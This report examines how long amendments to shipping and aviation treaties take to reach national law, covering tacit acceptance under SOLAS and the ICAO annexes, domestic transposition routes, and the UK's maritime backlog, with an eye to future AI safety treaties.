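# How long treaty amendments take to reach national law, and what that means for AI safety rules

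## What are the steps from an adopted amendment to an enforced rule?

Treaties on shipping and aviation keep most of their technical rules in annexes. An annex might set the number of lifeboats on a ship, or the steps an air traffic controller takes when an aircraft is in trouble. Accidents and new equipment make such rules out of date, so governments amend them often. If well over a hundred states had to formally ratify every change, it would take years. Two United Nations agencies run the best-known systems for avoiding that wait. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) oversees the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) oversees the annexes to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, signed in Chicago in 1944.

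Both rely on tacit acceptance, a procedure under which an amendment binds every party that does not object by a set date, unless enough parties object to block it. Marciniak (2022), in *Procedura milczącej zgody (tacit acceptance)*, traces it to the Chicago Convention and lists other names for it, including "opting out" and "negative ratification". Shipping adopted it later. According to IMO's *Conventions*, the agency's guide to its own treaties, governments amended the previous SOLAS treaty six times between 1966 and 1973, but none of those amendments received enough acceptances to enter into force. In 1974 the governments wrote a new convention that incorporated all those amendments and included tacit acceptance.

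Tacit acceptance shortens the time an amendment takes to bind states, but the amendment can then bind a state for months or years before it enters national law, which is what ship surveyors, prosecutors and judges work from. The domestic lag is the time from the date an amendment binds or applies internationally to the date somebody can enforce it under national law. Its length matters to anyone who would copy tacit acceptance into a treaty on the safety of artificial intelligence, where the rules might need changing more often than those on lifeboats.

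### A rule on lost containers, step by step

Shipping containers sometimes fall overboard, and those that float are a hazard to other vessels. A recent SOLAS amendment requires the master of a ship that loses containers to report the loss without delay to nearby ships, the nearest coastal state and the flag state, which is the state where the ship is registered and whose law governs it. A master who sees containers adrift must warn nearby ships and the nearest coastal state. The rule is small and requires no new equipment, but the British government plans to bring it into national law only in 2027.

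Article VIII of SOLAS, reprinted in i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*, sets out how such a rule is made. A government proposes an amendment, IMO's secretary-general circulates it at least six months ahead, and the Maritime Safety Committee votes on it. Every SOLAS party may vote, whether or not it belongs to IMO. Adoption requires two thirds of the parties present and voting, and at least a third of all parties must be present. The committee adopted the container rule on 23 May 2024, in a resolution mostly about fire safety. The text is in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* (2026).

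States may then reject the amendment during an objection window, which by default lasts two years from the day the secretary-general sends the text to governments. The committee can set a different length by a two-thirds vote, but it must be at least one year. Silence counts as acceptance, so the amendment is blocked for everyone only if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objecting parties' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's gross tonnage (a measure of ships' internal volume). For the container rule, the committee set the date of deemed acceptance at 1 July 2025, a little over thirteen months after adoption, so the window was close to the shortest the treaty allows.

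A state that objects alone is not bound by the amendment, but it cannot stop the amendment from taking effect for others. The United Kingdom opted out of one of the April 1992 amendments this way in December 1993. The procedure applies only to the technical chapters. Changes to the treaty's articles, or to the general provisions in Chapter I of its annex, still need express acceptance by two thirds of the parties.

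An amendment enters into force, and so binds states, six months after deemed acceptance. For the container rule that was 1 January 2026, as IMO's *Raft of shipping rules in force from 1 January 2026* (2026) confirms. Before that date, a government that will not be ready can still notify IMO that it exempts itself for up to a year, or for longer if the committee allowed for that at adoption. i-law's list of amendments up to 2018 includes an exemption that gave Panama until January 1997 to apply a rule that bound others a year earlier. It also lists a one-year later start for Egypt on another set of amendments.

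The next step is transposition, the writing of an international rule into national law. The United Kingdom applies SOLAS Chapter V, on safety of navigation, through regulations of 2020. These contain a dynamic reference, a clause meant to apply the treaty text as amended from time to time. Five weeks before the container rule took effect internationally, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency (2025), in *MIN 728 (M+F) Upcoming SOLAS chapter V amendment*, told shipowners that the clause did not capture the new reporting duty and that replacement regulations should be in force by the end of 2026. By September 2026 the government was consulting on a draft titled *The Merchant Shipping (Safety of Navigation) Regulations 2027*. Other amendments from the same January 2026 batch were not delayed. A government *Written statement to Parliament* describes new checks on lifeboat ventilation that took effect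 in British law on the day they bound the country internationally.

The last step is inspection and penalties, where IMO has no powers. *The Mandatory Nature of International Maritime Organization Conventions* (Abashidze, 2025) finds the main duty in Article 94 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which requires each flag state to exercise effective control over its ships. Flag states inspect and certify their own vessels and set the fines. A second check is port state control, the inspection of foreign ships by the state whose port they visit. Port inspectors normally accept a ship's certificates, but they can stop it from sailing if they have clear grounds to think it does not match them. They can do little about an offence on the high seas, where, according to IMO, the flag state imposes the penalty. This applies when a container is lost in mid-ocean. The British draft includes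 a regulation on danger messages and provides for imprisonment, fines and the detention of ships, but those penalties do not apply to the new duty until ministers sign the draft.

### Bound abroad, with no rule to apply at home

With an ordinary treaty, a government can pass any legislation it needs before it takes on the commitment. IMO observes that many states sign subject to later ratification for this reason. Under tacit acceptance, an amendment takes effect on the date set in the resolution, whether or not a government has finished drafting its legislation, and binds every state that did not object.

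A country's constitution partly determines what happens there on that date. In a dualist state, a treaty creates obligations only between governments until a national act gives it effect. In the United Kingdom, the standard example, a British shipmaster owes duties under the Merchant Shipping Act 1995 and the regulations that ministers make under it, and a court cannot convict anyone of breaching SOLAS itself. In a monist state, treaties can apply directly. The Dutch constitution gives this effect to treaty provisions whose content can bind everyone, once the government has published them. Poland's does much the same for ratified and published agreements, except where their application depends on a statute. Many countries mix the two approaches, and American courts decide treaty by treaty whether they can apply the text as it stands.

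Some rules probably take effect in monist states with no domestic lag, but publication takes time, and many technical provisions are deliberately incomplete. *Annex B* (2026), the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's September draft guidance, points to SOLAS requirements that a shipowner must meet "to the satisfaction of the Administration". These are of little use until a national authority decides what will satisfy it. Penalties are the bigger obstacle. SOLAS leaves them to governments, and criminal courts generally cannot punish conduct unless a law sets a punishment for it. A master in a monist state may therefore be legally required from the first day to report lost containers, yet face no fine for failing to do so.

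Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which codifies the general rules on treaties, a state may not use its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty. A state that is late in putting an amendment into national law is therefore in breach, and other governments can complain. Their complaints don't help a port inspector, because the breach is the state's and the shipowner may have broken no law that a local court can apply.

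### The SOLAS calendar

Under the treaty, an amendment takes at least eighteen months from adoption to enter into force, with twelve months for objections and six more before the rule binds. The default is thirty months. In practice, the date often also depends on a four-year cycle, an older practice that IMO's *Guidance on entry into force of amendments to the 1974 SOLAS Convention* (2014) revived, starting on 1 January 2020. An amendment adopted less than eighteen months before one of the cycle's entry dates waits for the next one.

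As a result, the wait varies widely. Among the amendments that entered into force in January 2020, i-law lists one set from May 2016 and another from May 2018, so the first took about 43 months and the second about 19. Under the guidance, an ordinary amendment adopted in late 2018 could not enter into force until January 2024, five years later.

The committee can act faster than the normal cycle allows after a serious casualty or near miss, if similar incidents are likely across much of the world fleet and existing rules are inadequate or missing. It can also act faster when another regulatory regime changes and IMO cannot deal with the consequences in any other way. The scheme does not cover codes with their own amendment cycle, such as the one on dangerous goods. The container rule also benefited from an exception. *Future IMO and ILO Legislation* (2025), by Lloyd's Register, which surveys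 and certifies ships, explains that IMO agreed an additional date of 1 January 2026 because of the coronavirus pandemic. On the normal cycle, the rule would have waited until 1 January 2028.

The next regular date is now January 2028. *IMO MSC 111 Meeting summary* (2026), by LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's ship registry, reports that amendments adopted in May 2026 are due to take effect then. It also mentions draft amendments on ships' fuel that the committee intends for 1 July 2028, six months off the cycle, so the calendar is not rigid. Some rules can also be applied before they become binding. New rules on the ladders that harbour pilots climb were adopted in June 2025 and become binding only in 2028, but IMO's *Voluntary early implementation of the amendments to SOLAS regulation V/23* (2025) covers their earlier use by governments that choose it.

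### The ICAO calendar

Aviation allows less time than shipping and sets more dates along the way. Under Article 37 of the Chicago Convention, states undertake to make their aviation rules as uniform as practicable, and ICAO adopts standards for this purpose. Its Council, a permanent body of 36 elected states, adopts them as annexes to the convention. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2022) explains that, under Article 90, states have three months to register disapproval after ICAO submits an amendment to them, or longer if ICAO's Council so decides. Only a majority of all contracting states can block the amendment, a higher bar than the one third in SOLAS.

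Under Article 38, a single state that cannot or will not comply instead sends ICAO a notified difference, a formal notice that its rules or practices depart from the standard. ICAO treats this as separate from a vote of disapproval, and a government that has cast such a vote must still file its differences. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 53 to Annex 11* (2024), the letter that announced a change to the rules on air traffic services, describes standards as having "conditional binding force", meaning that they bind a state to the extent that it has not notified a difference. A ministry that is behind with its drafting can therefore stay within the convention by notifying a difference, which is easier than any option under SOLAS.

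Amendment 53 to Annex 11 shows the usual sequence. Part of it requires authorities to keep contact details for air traffic centres up to date in a shared directory, so that airlines and rescue services can reach the right centre when an aircraft is in distress. The Council adopted the amendment on 18 March 2024. States had until 22 July to disapprove it, and it became effective that day, which in ICAO's usage means that its text was final. They had until 28 October to notify differences. The applicability date, from which states should be applying the amended standard, was 28 November 2024. The next year's amendment followed almost the same schedule. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 54 to Annex 11* (2025) lists 2 April as the adoption date, 4 August as the effective date, 27 October as the deadline for notifying differences and 27 November as the applicability date.

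### Lead time and domestic lag

The lead time is the period between an amendment's adoption and its entry into force (or, in aviation, its applicability), and states are supposed to use it to prepare. ICAO attaches a list of tasks to its letter on Amendment 53: finding out which rule-making process applies, planning the work, drafting the changes to national regulations, adopting them, filing and publishing any differences, and training the staff. A government that finishes these tasks before the binding date has a domestic lag of zero, however long the work took.

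| Step | Lost-container rule (SOLAS) | Amendment 53 (ICAO, Annex 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 23 May 2024 | 18 March 2024 |
| End of objection window | 1 July 2025 | 22 July 2024 |
| Notice of a state's own departure | Exemption notice, before 1 January 2026 | Differences, before 28 October 2024 |
| Binding or applicable | 1 January 2026 | 28 November 2024 |
| Lead time | About 19 months | About 8 months |
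| National law | United Kingdom: planned for 2027 | Expected to take states one to two years |

Britain's new regulations on lost containers could take effect in January 2027 at the earliest, more than 31 months after the SOLAS amendment was adopted. The first 19 months are lead time, which every SOLAS party had. The rest, at least twelve months, is domestic lag, and it will grow if the regulations start later in the year.

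ICAO expected many states to implement Amendment 53 late. Its impact assessment estimated that implementation would take one to two years, but the lead time was eight months. A typical state that started at adoption would therefore finish four to sixteen months after the applicability date. The estimate is generous for the directory rule because it includes staff training and a later review as well as the legal work. For the other part of the amendment, a revised definition of "flight plan", the same one to two years covers little more than changing national regulations and issuing guidance to inspectors. Amendment 54 was easier, and ICAO expected it to take less than a year and require no significant change to national rules.

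Some late enforcement dates don't count as lag because the treaty itself allows them. The resolution that contains the container rule also requires better fire detection on the vehicle decks of passenger ships, and it gives ships built before 2026 until their first survey on or after 1 January 2028 to fit it. A state that enforces this requirement on those ships from 2028 is on time. In other cases, national law already covers the amendment. When the European Commission reviewed a set of ICAO amendments in 2022, it found that EU rules already covered a new standard on systems that warn pilots of a runway overrun, but that electronic pilot licences would need new EU legislation. The lag ends when a state can enforce the new rule, even if no inspector has yet checked a ship or aircraft against it.

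## How does an amendment become national law, and which route is fastest?

A treaty amendment can enter national law in five main ways. A parliament can pass a new statute, a minister can make a regulation under an existing statute, or a specialist agency can issue a rule. Some constitutions let officials and courts apply the treaty text itself once the government has published it. Under a dynamic reference, national law follows the treaty text as it changes, without a new statute, regulation or rule. The delay ranges from none to more than a decade, and many countries use more than one of these routes.

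### A new statute

A government that needs a statute has to draft a bill and find time for it in parliament. Ireland depends on this route for much of its shipping law, and in March 2021 the transport minister explained why in an answer to the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament. Under the Irish constitution, a convention becomes domestic law only if the Oireachtas decides it should, and a statute can give effect only to the convention as it stands at the time of enactment. When IMO later amends the convention, the statute's definition still refers to the old text, and the minister cannot make regulations for the new text until the Oireachtas updates that definition. IMO amends its treaties so often that keeping the definitions current would, the minister said, take a new statute "nearly on an annual basis".

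Ireland has not kept up that pace. According to a table in the minister's answer, any amendment after 2012 to SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, needs an act of parliament. In early 2021, Irish statutes were therefore about eight years behind on SOLAS, although EU regulations apply some IMO rules in Ireland anyway, such as the code on ship and port security. The table also lists a 2007 convention on removing wrecks that still needed a statute.

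### A regulation under an existing statute

Many countries set out the main duties, powers and penalties in statutes and leave technical detail to ministers. Dorota Lost-Siemińska, a senior lawyer at IMO, compares the methods in a chapter of Nawrot and Pepłowska-Dąbrowska's *Maritime Safety in Europe* (2021). Malta gives its minister unusually wide powers. Under its Merchant Shipping Act, the minister can make regulations to give effect to the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships (MARPOL), other treaties on marine pollution, and any amendment to these treaties that Malta has accepted. The minister can also bring a rule into force before the treaty itself takes effect.

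In the United Kingdom, a regulation of this kind is a statutory instrument. A department decides what the rule should achieve, estimates its costs, consults the people it affects and drafts the text. Some instruments also need another department's consent. The opening lines of the *Merchant Shipping (Polar Code) (Safety) Regulations 2025* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, record that the minister consulted those affected and obtained the Treasury's consent.

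Robert Courts, then the minister for shipping and aviation, estimated that the process takes about two years from the first announcement to the statute book. That is longer than the 19 months between the adoption of the lost-container rule and its entry into force. He gave the estimate on 19 October 2021 to the House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee, which was asking about late transport rules, including a backlog of maritime ones (*Oral evidence*, 2021). One member, Lord Lisvane, suggested that drafting is usually the bottleneck. Courts replied that the policy work before drafting takes longer, because shipping rules are highly technical and need legal and economic experts to assess their impact. He agreed that more policy and analysis staff would bring quicker results.

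Courts called the two years his own estimate and not "a scientific piece of evidence", and he did not divide it into months. He also had a reason to stress how slow the work is, because the committee wanted him to explain delays. The history of one late aviation rule partly supports him. After an accident in January 2013, British investigators made a recommendation on reporting obstacles to aircraft, such as cranes. The department accepted it in December 2014. It then consulted the Ministry of Defence, the national mapping agency and others, and did not decide to legislate until April 2019, more than four years after accepting the recommendation. The order followed about two years later, in 2021. But Courts accepted that someone should have taken charge of the matter sooner, so part of the four years was neglect.

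The policy work on a treaty amendment ought to be shorter, because governments have already agreed on the text. But Lost-Siemińska says national drafters still have to settle whether existing law already deals with the problem, which ships the rule should cover, who will issue certificates and what the sanctions will be. She thinks it helps drafters to attend the IMO meetings that produce the text. In many countries they can't, because the same few people draft every other kind of legislation.

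Governments can legislate faster when they have to, as British ministers did during the coronavirus pandemic. One way is to postpone the analysis. Members of the Lords committee complained that the department had asked them to approve an instrument on heavy goods vehicles before its impact assessment was ready. Robert Courts, the minister, answered that the matter was of great public concern.

### Agency rulemaking

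In the United States, Congress often leaves technical rules to an agency, which publishes a proposal, takes public comments and then issues a final rule. This can take less than a year. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on substances that damage the ozone layer, provides an example. Its parties agreed that developed countries would stop producing and consuming methyl bromide, a pesticide, by 2005, except for "critical uses" that the parties approve at their meetings.

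*Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Randolph and Edwards, 2006) sets out the American timetable. The parties approved the exemptions for 2005 in March 2004. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a rule to implement them on 25 August and published the final rule on 23 December, nine days before the ban began.

The EPA's nine months were much shorter than Courts's two years, but the agency had done much of the analysis beforehand. It asked for applications in May 2002, and its biologists and economists reviewed them before the United States submitted its request to the treaty's secretariat in February 2003. The work took 31 months from the call for applications. For the 2006 exemptions, the EPA needed about seven months after the parties' approval and issued its final rule on 6 February, five weeks into the year it covered. A ministry could likewise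 shorten the domestic lag on a shipping rule by doing the policy work while IMO is still negotiating the text.

### Direct application of the treaty

In a monist state, treaty amendments should apply directly, without a national rule, but much work at home can remain. In Poland, for example, a treaty applies only after it is published. According to Marciniak, of the Polish foreign ministry, Polish ministries for a long time took no domestic steps on tacitly accepted amendments. Many officials believed that because Poland could accept an amendment by staying silent, it had no procedure to follow at home either.

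The government first corrected this for a set of amendments to the convention on seafarers' training. These amendments bound Poland from 1 January 2012, and the president ratified them that December. In 2015 the government turned to the larger treaties. It ratified the MARPOL amendments of 1985 to 2014 and the SOLAS amendments of 1988 to 2012 in bulk, and published them in 2016. Translators had to put long technical annexes into Polish. Officials had to publish even outdated amendments, because the later ones that modified them would have made no sense alone. They added a consolidated text of both conventions to help readers find the current rules.

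In 2021, Lost-Siemińska called the Polish process long and cumbersome because parliament must approve each amendment. Marciniak wrote a year later that the cabinet can approve most amendments without a vote in parliament. His account is probably the better guide to recent practice because he cites individual approvals since 2016, some on time and some late. He thinks a ministry can finish within the objection window if it starts early and translates quickly. But Poland was still behind on some treaties. For example, the 1998 and 2004 amendments to the convention on search and rescue at sea had apparently gone through no Polish procedure.

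Marciniak insists on cabinet approval because he regards each amendment as a new agreement between states rather than a decision of an IMO committee. On that view, Poland's law on treaties applies, and publishing the amendment is not enough. Croatia, Estonia, Finland and Germany also put amendments through national approval. Finland regularly objects to an amendment to gain time, then withdraws the objection once its own procedure is complete. This keeps Finland from breaching the treaty, but the amendment still enters Finnish law late. Austria changed its constitution to deal with the problem.

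Other governments act much later. Lost-Siemińska reports that IMO sometimes receives a formal acceptance of an amendment 10 to 15 years after it entered into force. The late acceptance has no effect under the treaty, but it suggests that the amendment was missing from national law all that time.

### Dynamic reference

British law calls a dynamic reference an ambulatory reference. Section 106 of the Deregulation Act 2015 allows ambulatory references in shipping regulations, through a clause it added to the Merchant Shipping Act 1995. When ministers make a regulation that refers to an international instrument, they can provide that the reference means the instrument "as modified from time to time". If a new instrument replaces the old one, the reference moves to the replacement. The official explanatory note, *Section 106*, contrasts this with a fixed reference to the version that existed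 when ministers made the regulation. Ireland's difficulty comes from fixed references.

After the 2015 act, ministers still had to write the clause into each existing set of regulations, and every rewrite went through the ordinary regulation route. The regulations on lifeboats and other life-saving equipment date from 2020, those on fire protection from 2023 and those on cargoes from 2024. A country that adopts dynamic reference therefore has to use the slower route once for each set of regulations, but saves time on each later amendment.

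The cargo regulations show how the clause works. They require ships to follow IMO's code on solid bulk cargoes, such as ores. IMO revises the code every two years, and a new edition became mandatory internationally on 1 January 2025. The British regulations referred to the new edition from that day, so the domestic lag was zero. *Changes to international law*, Kane's ministerial statement of January 2025, lists this change along with stricter pollution rules for the Red Sea. The rules on garbage also took effect through a dynamic reference, while those on oil used a provision that copies MARPOL's own procedure. Opperman's *Changes to international maritime law* (2024) reported SOLAS amendments that took effect automatically on 1 January 2024.

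A much larger batch took effect on 1 January 2026. Mather's statement for that year, *Changes to international maritime law*, covers about twenty IMO resolutions from that date. They included standards for cranes and winches on ships, a ban on firefighting foams that contain a persistent pollutant, and compulsory training for seafarers on preventing violence and harassment. Some changes were tiny, such as updating the name of a qualification for people who inspect protective coatings because the professional body behind it had changed its own name. Under the regulation route, officials would have had to prepare an instrument for that as well, or leave the old name in British law.

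| Route | Who acts | What takes the time | Dated example |
|---|---|---|---|
| New statute | Parliament, on a government bill | Drafting and parliamentary time | Ireland, March 2021: SOLAS amendments after 2012 still needed a statute |
| Regulation | A minister | Policy work, impact analysis, consultation | UK order on aircraft obstacles: decision in April 2019, order in 2021 |
| Agency rule | A specialist agency | Analysis and public comment | US methyl bromide exemptions: March 2004 to 23 December 2004 |
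| Direct application | The government approves and publishes the text | Approval and translation | Poland: SOLAS amendments of 1988 to 2012, published in 2016 |
| Dynamic reference | Nobody, once the clause exists | Writing the clause the first time | UK cargo code: binding abroad and at home on 1 January 2025 |

The examples come from different countries and involve different kinds of rule, so they can't show exactly how much faster one route is than another. Dynamic reference is clearly the fastest where it works, because it needs no domestic decision for each amendment. Direct application could be as fast in theory, but in Poland it was among the slowest. The difference in speed between an agency and a ministry may be smaller than it looks, because the EPA began its analysis early.

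### What a dynamic reference cannot do

A dynamic reference updates the content of a duty that national law already imposes. Courts gave the Lords committee the example of a regulation that requires shipowners to carry the number of lifeboats stated in an official notice. If the notice changes the number from two to four, an owner with two lifeboats now commits an offence, but the regulation had already created that offence before the number changed. His example concerned a notice that a British agency can revise by itself, and a reference to a treaty works the same way.

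If an amendment creates a new kind of duty, existing national law may not make it an offence to breach that duty, so each country has to decide what conduct to punish and how severely. Inspectors' powers to board, detain or demand documents also come from national law.

A related limit affected the lost-container rule, because a dynamic reference covers only the treaty provisions it names. The clause in the regulations for that SOLAS chapter did not cover the duty to report lost containers, although Mather's statement lists another change to the same chapter as effective from 1 January 2026. That change requires new container ships and bulk carriers above a certain size to carry instruments that record how far they roll. IMO also amended MARPOL so that ships would not have to report lost containers of harmful substances twice, and it confirms that the SOLAS and MARPOL reporting amendments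 entered into force on the same day. Mather's statement assigns the MARPOL change to regulations of 2024, while the SOLAS duty has to wait for new regulations.

A dynamic reference can make an amendment binding overnight, but a government still has to find the staff and budget to apply it. The 2026 changes include new reports on ships' fuel use, and flag states must check and approve parts of each ship's energy plan. The training on harassment required guidance for every approved training provider in the country. IMO's audits often find that maritime authorities are short of both staff and money.

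### Scrutiny and notice

Automatic updating allows a rule to change without a vote in the national parliament. British ministers have promised to tell Parliament about each set of changes, but their statements come too late to allow much scrutiny. The government published Kane's statement on 14 January 2025, two weeks after the changes took effect. It published Mather's statement on 16 December 2025, about two weeks before most of the changes began, but Parliament could no longer press for an objection to a SOLAS amendment because the objection window had already closed. A statement made soon after adoption would avoid this problem without delaying the amendment.

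Supporters of dynamic reference can reply that Parliament granted the power in 2015 and can take it back, and that most changes are too technical to interest many members. The renamed qualification for coating inspectors is an example. But the same batch also included what the minister called "significant new requirements" for fire safety on passenger ships with vehicle decks. Marciniak warns that technical rules can matter a great deal and have financial consequences.

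Under New Zealand's guidelines, which Lost-Siemińska summarises, incorporation by reference is suitable for long or complex documents that cover only technical matters and directly affect few citizens. It may also suit texts agreed with foreign governments, or those that fill in details of a policy Parliament has already approved. Most shipping rules would meet these criteria, but a rule that affected much of the public would be less likely to.

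Shipowners and crews also need to be able to find the current text. In New Zealand, the authority must certify a correct copy of the material, let the public inspect it for free, and announce it in the official gazette and online. Lost-Siemińska, who examined several legal systems, concludes that whichever route a country uses, an international text must be publicly available to bind anyone.

A publication requirement can cancel the time that a dynamic reference saves. Poland's Maritime Safety Act of 2011 applies IMO conventions and their later amendments, but only once the government has published those amendments. For the next five years, the act therefore did not cover the SOLAS amendments that the government had left unpublished. Britain avoids this delay partly because it can use IMO's English text as it stands.

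### Can a foreign body make national law?

A dynamic reference gives governments meeting abroad some control over the content of national law, and some constitutions limit this. An American appeals court considered the problem in the methyl bromide case, in which the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, challenged the EPA's rule for 2005. The parties to the Montreal Protocol had approved critical uses of 8,942 metric tons in the United States, of which up to 7,659 could come from new production and imports. They had decided that countries should allow new supplies only if existing stocks were insufficient, and only after taking every feasible step to reduce use. The EPA authorised the full 7,659 tons, although the stockpile seemed to be at least as large as the whole allowance for the year. The NRDC argued that this broke the parties' decisions and was therefore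 unlawful.

On 29 August 2006 the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled for the EPA. It held that the parties' decisions were not "law" under the Clean Air Act, the statute that implements the treaty, so American courts could not enforce them. It did not decide whether the EPA had followed them. Judge Randolph wrote that the treaty contained only an "agreement to agree" on exemptions, and that the later decisions filled gaps in the treaty's text rather than interpreting it.

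If the decisions were law, he reasoned, Congress would have either delegated lawmaking to an international body or authorised changes to a treaty without the president's signature or the Senate's approval, and both were constitutionally doubtful. He avoided that question by treating the decisions as political commitments, which governments enforce by negotiating with one another. He imagined a treaty with France and Germany to save fuel. If the three governments later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, he argued, nobody would say that American law had changed.

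The passage on delegation drew most of the attention, according to *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a post published a week after the ruling on the international law blog Opinio Juris. The court said that such a delegation would raise serious constitutional questions, but did not hold that it is unconstitutional. Judge Edwards, who agreed with the result, called the holding "precise and limited". He stressed that the case did not settle whether American courts must follow the judgments of an international tribunal that the United States has agreed to obey.

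The ruling also left the US Clean Air Act's dynamic reference in place. The Act defines the Montreal Protocol to include amendments that have entered into force and "adjustments", which are changes the parties can make without ratification. Both sides agreed that the disputed decisions were not adjustments, so the court did not need to test that definition. Congress was more cautious about methyl bromide. In the same Act, it used a fixed reference, telling the EPA to follow the treaty's phase-out schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998 and to be no stricter.

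A SOLAS amendment is closer to an adjustment than to the decisions in this case, because it changes the treaty's own text through a procedure that every party accepted on joining. Judge Randolph's concern about treaty changes without the Senate's approval could still apply, and the case does not firmly settle whether it does. Marciniak notes that the American government occasionally avoids the issue by telling IMO that a particular amendment will bind the United States only after its express consent. An agency can also put the amendment through its own rulemaking, as the EPA did, so that American courts enforce a domestic rule.

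## How late was the United Kingdom in adopting maritime amendments?

Several amendments on ship safety and seafarers' training entered British law four to seven years after they became binding internationally. Some rules on fire protection probably took more than fifteen years. The delays are unusually well documented because the House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee kept asking the Department for Transport about them. The department cleared its list of overdue rules in 2024, after missing two deadlines, and has since fallen behind on other rules.

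### What the figure of 381 counted

In early 2016 the department listed the international maritime rules that still had to be written into British law. *Shipping* (Sugg, 2018), a minister's written answer to the House of Lords, gives the list of 40 entries, which range from fire protection and radio equipment to sewage and the medical certification of seafarers. By May 2018 the department had finished six and was working on sixteen, and it planned to finish the rest by the end of 2020. Four of the entries were not legally overdue, because they concerned a treaty on hazardous cargoes that was not yet in force and one on ballast water that Britain had not joined.

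A much larger number, 381, appeared in a parliamentary question in November 2021, which cited a ministerial letter of 1 March 2018 and asked how many of "the 381 amendments to UK law" were still outstanding. The reply, the Department for Transport's *Shipping* (2021), described them instead as amendments to the international conventions that the department had identified as outstanding in 2017. Britain therefore had 381 treaty changes to implement, which required far fewer than 381 regulations, because one British instrument can implement many changes at once. The figure also does not measure how late each change was, and it counts a correction of wording the same as a new safety system.

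By the time of that reply, the government had completed 45 packages of maritime legislation since 2017. It expected twelve more statutory instruments to cover the rest of the 381.

### The 2021 audit and the missed deadline

The House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee questioned Robert Courts, the shipping minister, in October 2021 because the late order on aircraft obstacles had made members suspect that delay was common across his department. Its *17th Report of Session 2021–22* (2021) complained that international maritime rules had reached British law "many years, sometimes decades, after their due date" and that the department's date for catching up kept slipping.

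By then, Courts's officials had audited the department's unfinished legislation and found 13 overdue instruments needed to implement international maritime rules. These covered air pollution, radio, polar waters, enclosed spaces, seafarers' training, nuclear ships, bulk carriers, fire protection, ship construction, high-speed craft, special safety measures, cargoes and dangerous goods. Another seven maritime instruments were late for domestic reasons, such as an unmet recommendation from accident investigators. Courts used "backlog" only for the 13, because for each of them Britain had missed a date set by an outside body, so his definition matches the domestic lag.

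Courts promised to clear the 13 by the end of 2023. A few weeks later, the department's reply to the parliamentary question said early 2023, but later ministers kept to the original date. One instrument, on air pollution, took effect three days after Courts gave evidence. Nine were left by April 2022, six by the end of that year and four in May 2023.

Baroness Vere, who had taken over the shipping brief, assured the committee on 6 September 2023 that the work was on track, but wrote twelve days later that it was not. The House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *53rd Report of Session 2022–23* (2023) printed her letter and expressed "grave concerns" about the department's management of its legislation. Of the three remaining instruments, the one on special safety measures was going out to consultation late because officials had needed longer to work out new offences and penalties.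 She now expected to make it by the end of January 2024. The instruments on cargoes and dangerous goods were to follow in the spring.

The department finished work on the 2021 list during 2024. In October of that year, Baroness Randerson, a member of the committee, asked in the Lords whether Britain was up to date. Hendy (2024), the rail minister, confirmed in a letter of 13 November that British law now included every international measure on the list. His confirmation covered only those measures, and he warned that "small delays" could still occur.

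The list was fixed, so it left out anything that fell due after October 2021. For example, IMO adopted new rules on ships' carbon efficiency in June 2021, and they entered into force in November 2022. A month later, the department was still planning to put regulations to implement them before Parliament in early 2023. Vere described these regulations as "not part of the backlog", although they met Courts's definition of it.

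### How long the gaps were

The table compares the date each amendment became binding with the date of the British instrument. It includes two newer cases as well as the older backlog.

| Amendment | Binding internationally | UK instrument | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drills for entering enclosed spaces | 1 January 2015 | Early 2022 | About 7 years |
| Polar Code | 1 January 2017 | Winter of 2021–22 | About 5 years |
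| Seafarers' training, first set | 1 January 2017 | December 2022 at the earliest | At least 5 years 11 months |
| Seafarers' training, second set | 1 July 2018 | December 2022 at the earliest | At least 4 years 5 months |
| Fire protection, 20 resolutions | Various dates, the latest around 2020 | Approved in May 2023 | From about 3 years to under 20 |
| Exemption for unmanned barges | 1 November 2022 | Due before Parliament on 5 December 2022 | At least 34 days |
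| Seafarers' internet access and diet | 23 December 2024 | March 2026 | About 15 months |
| Lost containers | 1 January 2026 | Planned for 2027 | At least 12 months |

The enclosed-space rules require crews to practise entering and leaving places such as tanks and holds, where the air may be unsafe to breathe. The Polar Code sets standards for ships in Arctic and Antarctic waters. A progress report that Vere sent in December 2022 shows that the British regulations on both were in force by April 2022. The House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee published the progress report in its *22nd Report of Session 2022–23* (2022).

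The training amendments set requirements for crews on particular types of ship. According to *Merchant Shipping (Standards of Training, Certification and Watchkeeping) Regulations 2022* (2022) in Hansard, the official record of debates, ministers put the draft regulations before Parliament on 31 October 2022. The Lords did not debate them until 6 December, so they cannot have become law before then.

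The United Kingdom was late in adopting the barge rule, even though it had planned to meet the deadline. IMO had agreed that barges with no engine, crew or passengers could be exempted from certain surveys and certificates because they pose little or no pollution risk. The department planned to put the British regulations before Parliament on 10 October 2022, so that they would take effect with the treaty amendment on 1 November. Queen Elizabeth II died in September, and the period of national mourning pushed the date back to 5 December.

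Vere called this a one-month delay, but she was counting to the day Parliament would receive the regulations. The original plan left 22 days between that day and the day they took effect. If the department kept that interval, the exemption began in late December, about eight weeks late. The delay probably did little harm to safety, because the amendment relaxed a rule.

### Were the fire rules twenty years late?

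Britain had last updated its fire protection regulations for large ships in 2003. IMO kept amending the fire chapter of SOLAS, and by 2023 British law did not reflect 20 IMO resolutions, although Britain had supported the amendments. They covered matters such as passenger cabin balconies, gas-measuring instruments on tankers, vehicle spaces and fire tests for ship materials. In 2023 a single set of regulations brought them all into national law, replacing the 2003 rules and a 1998 set for older ships.

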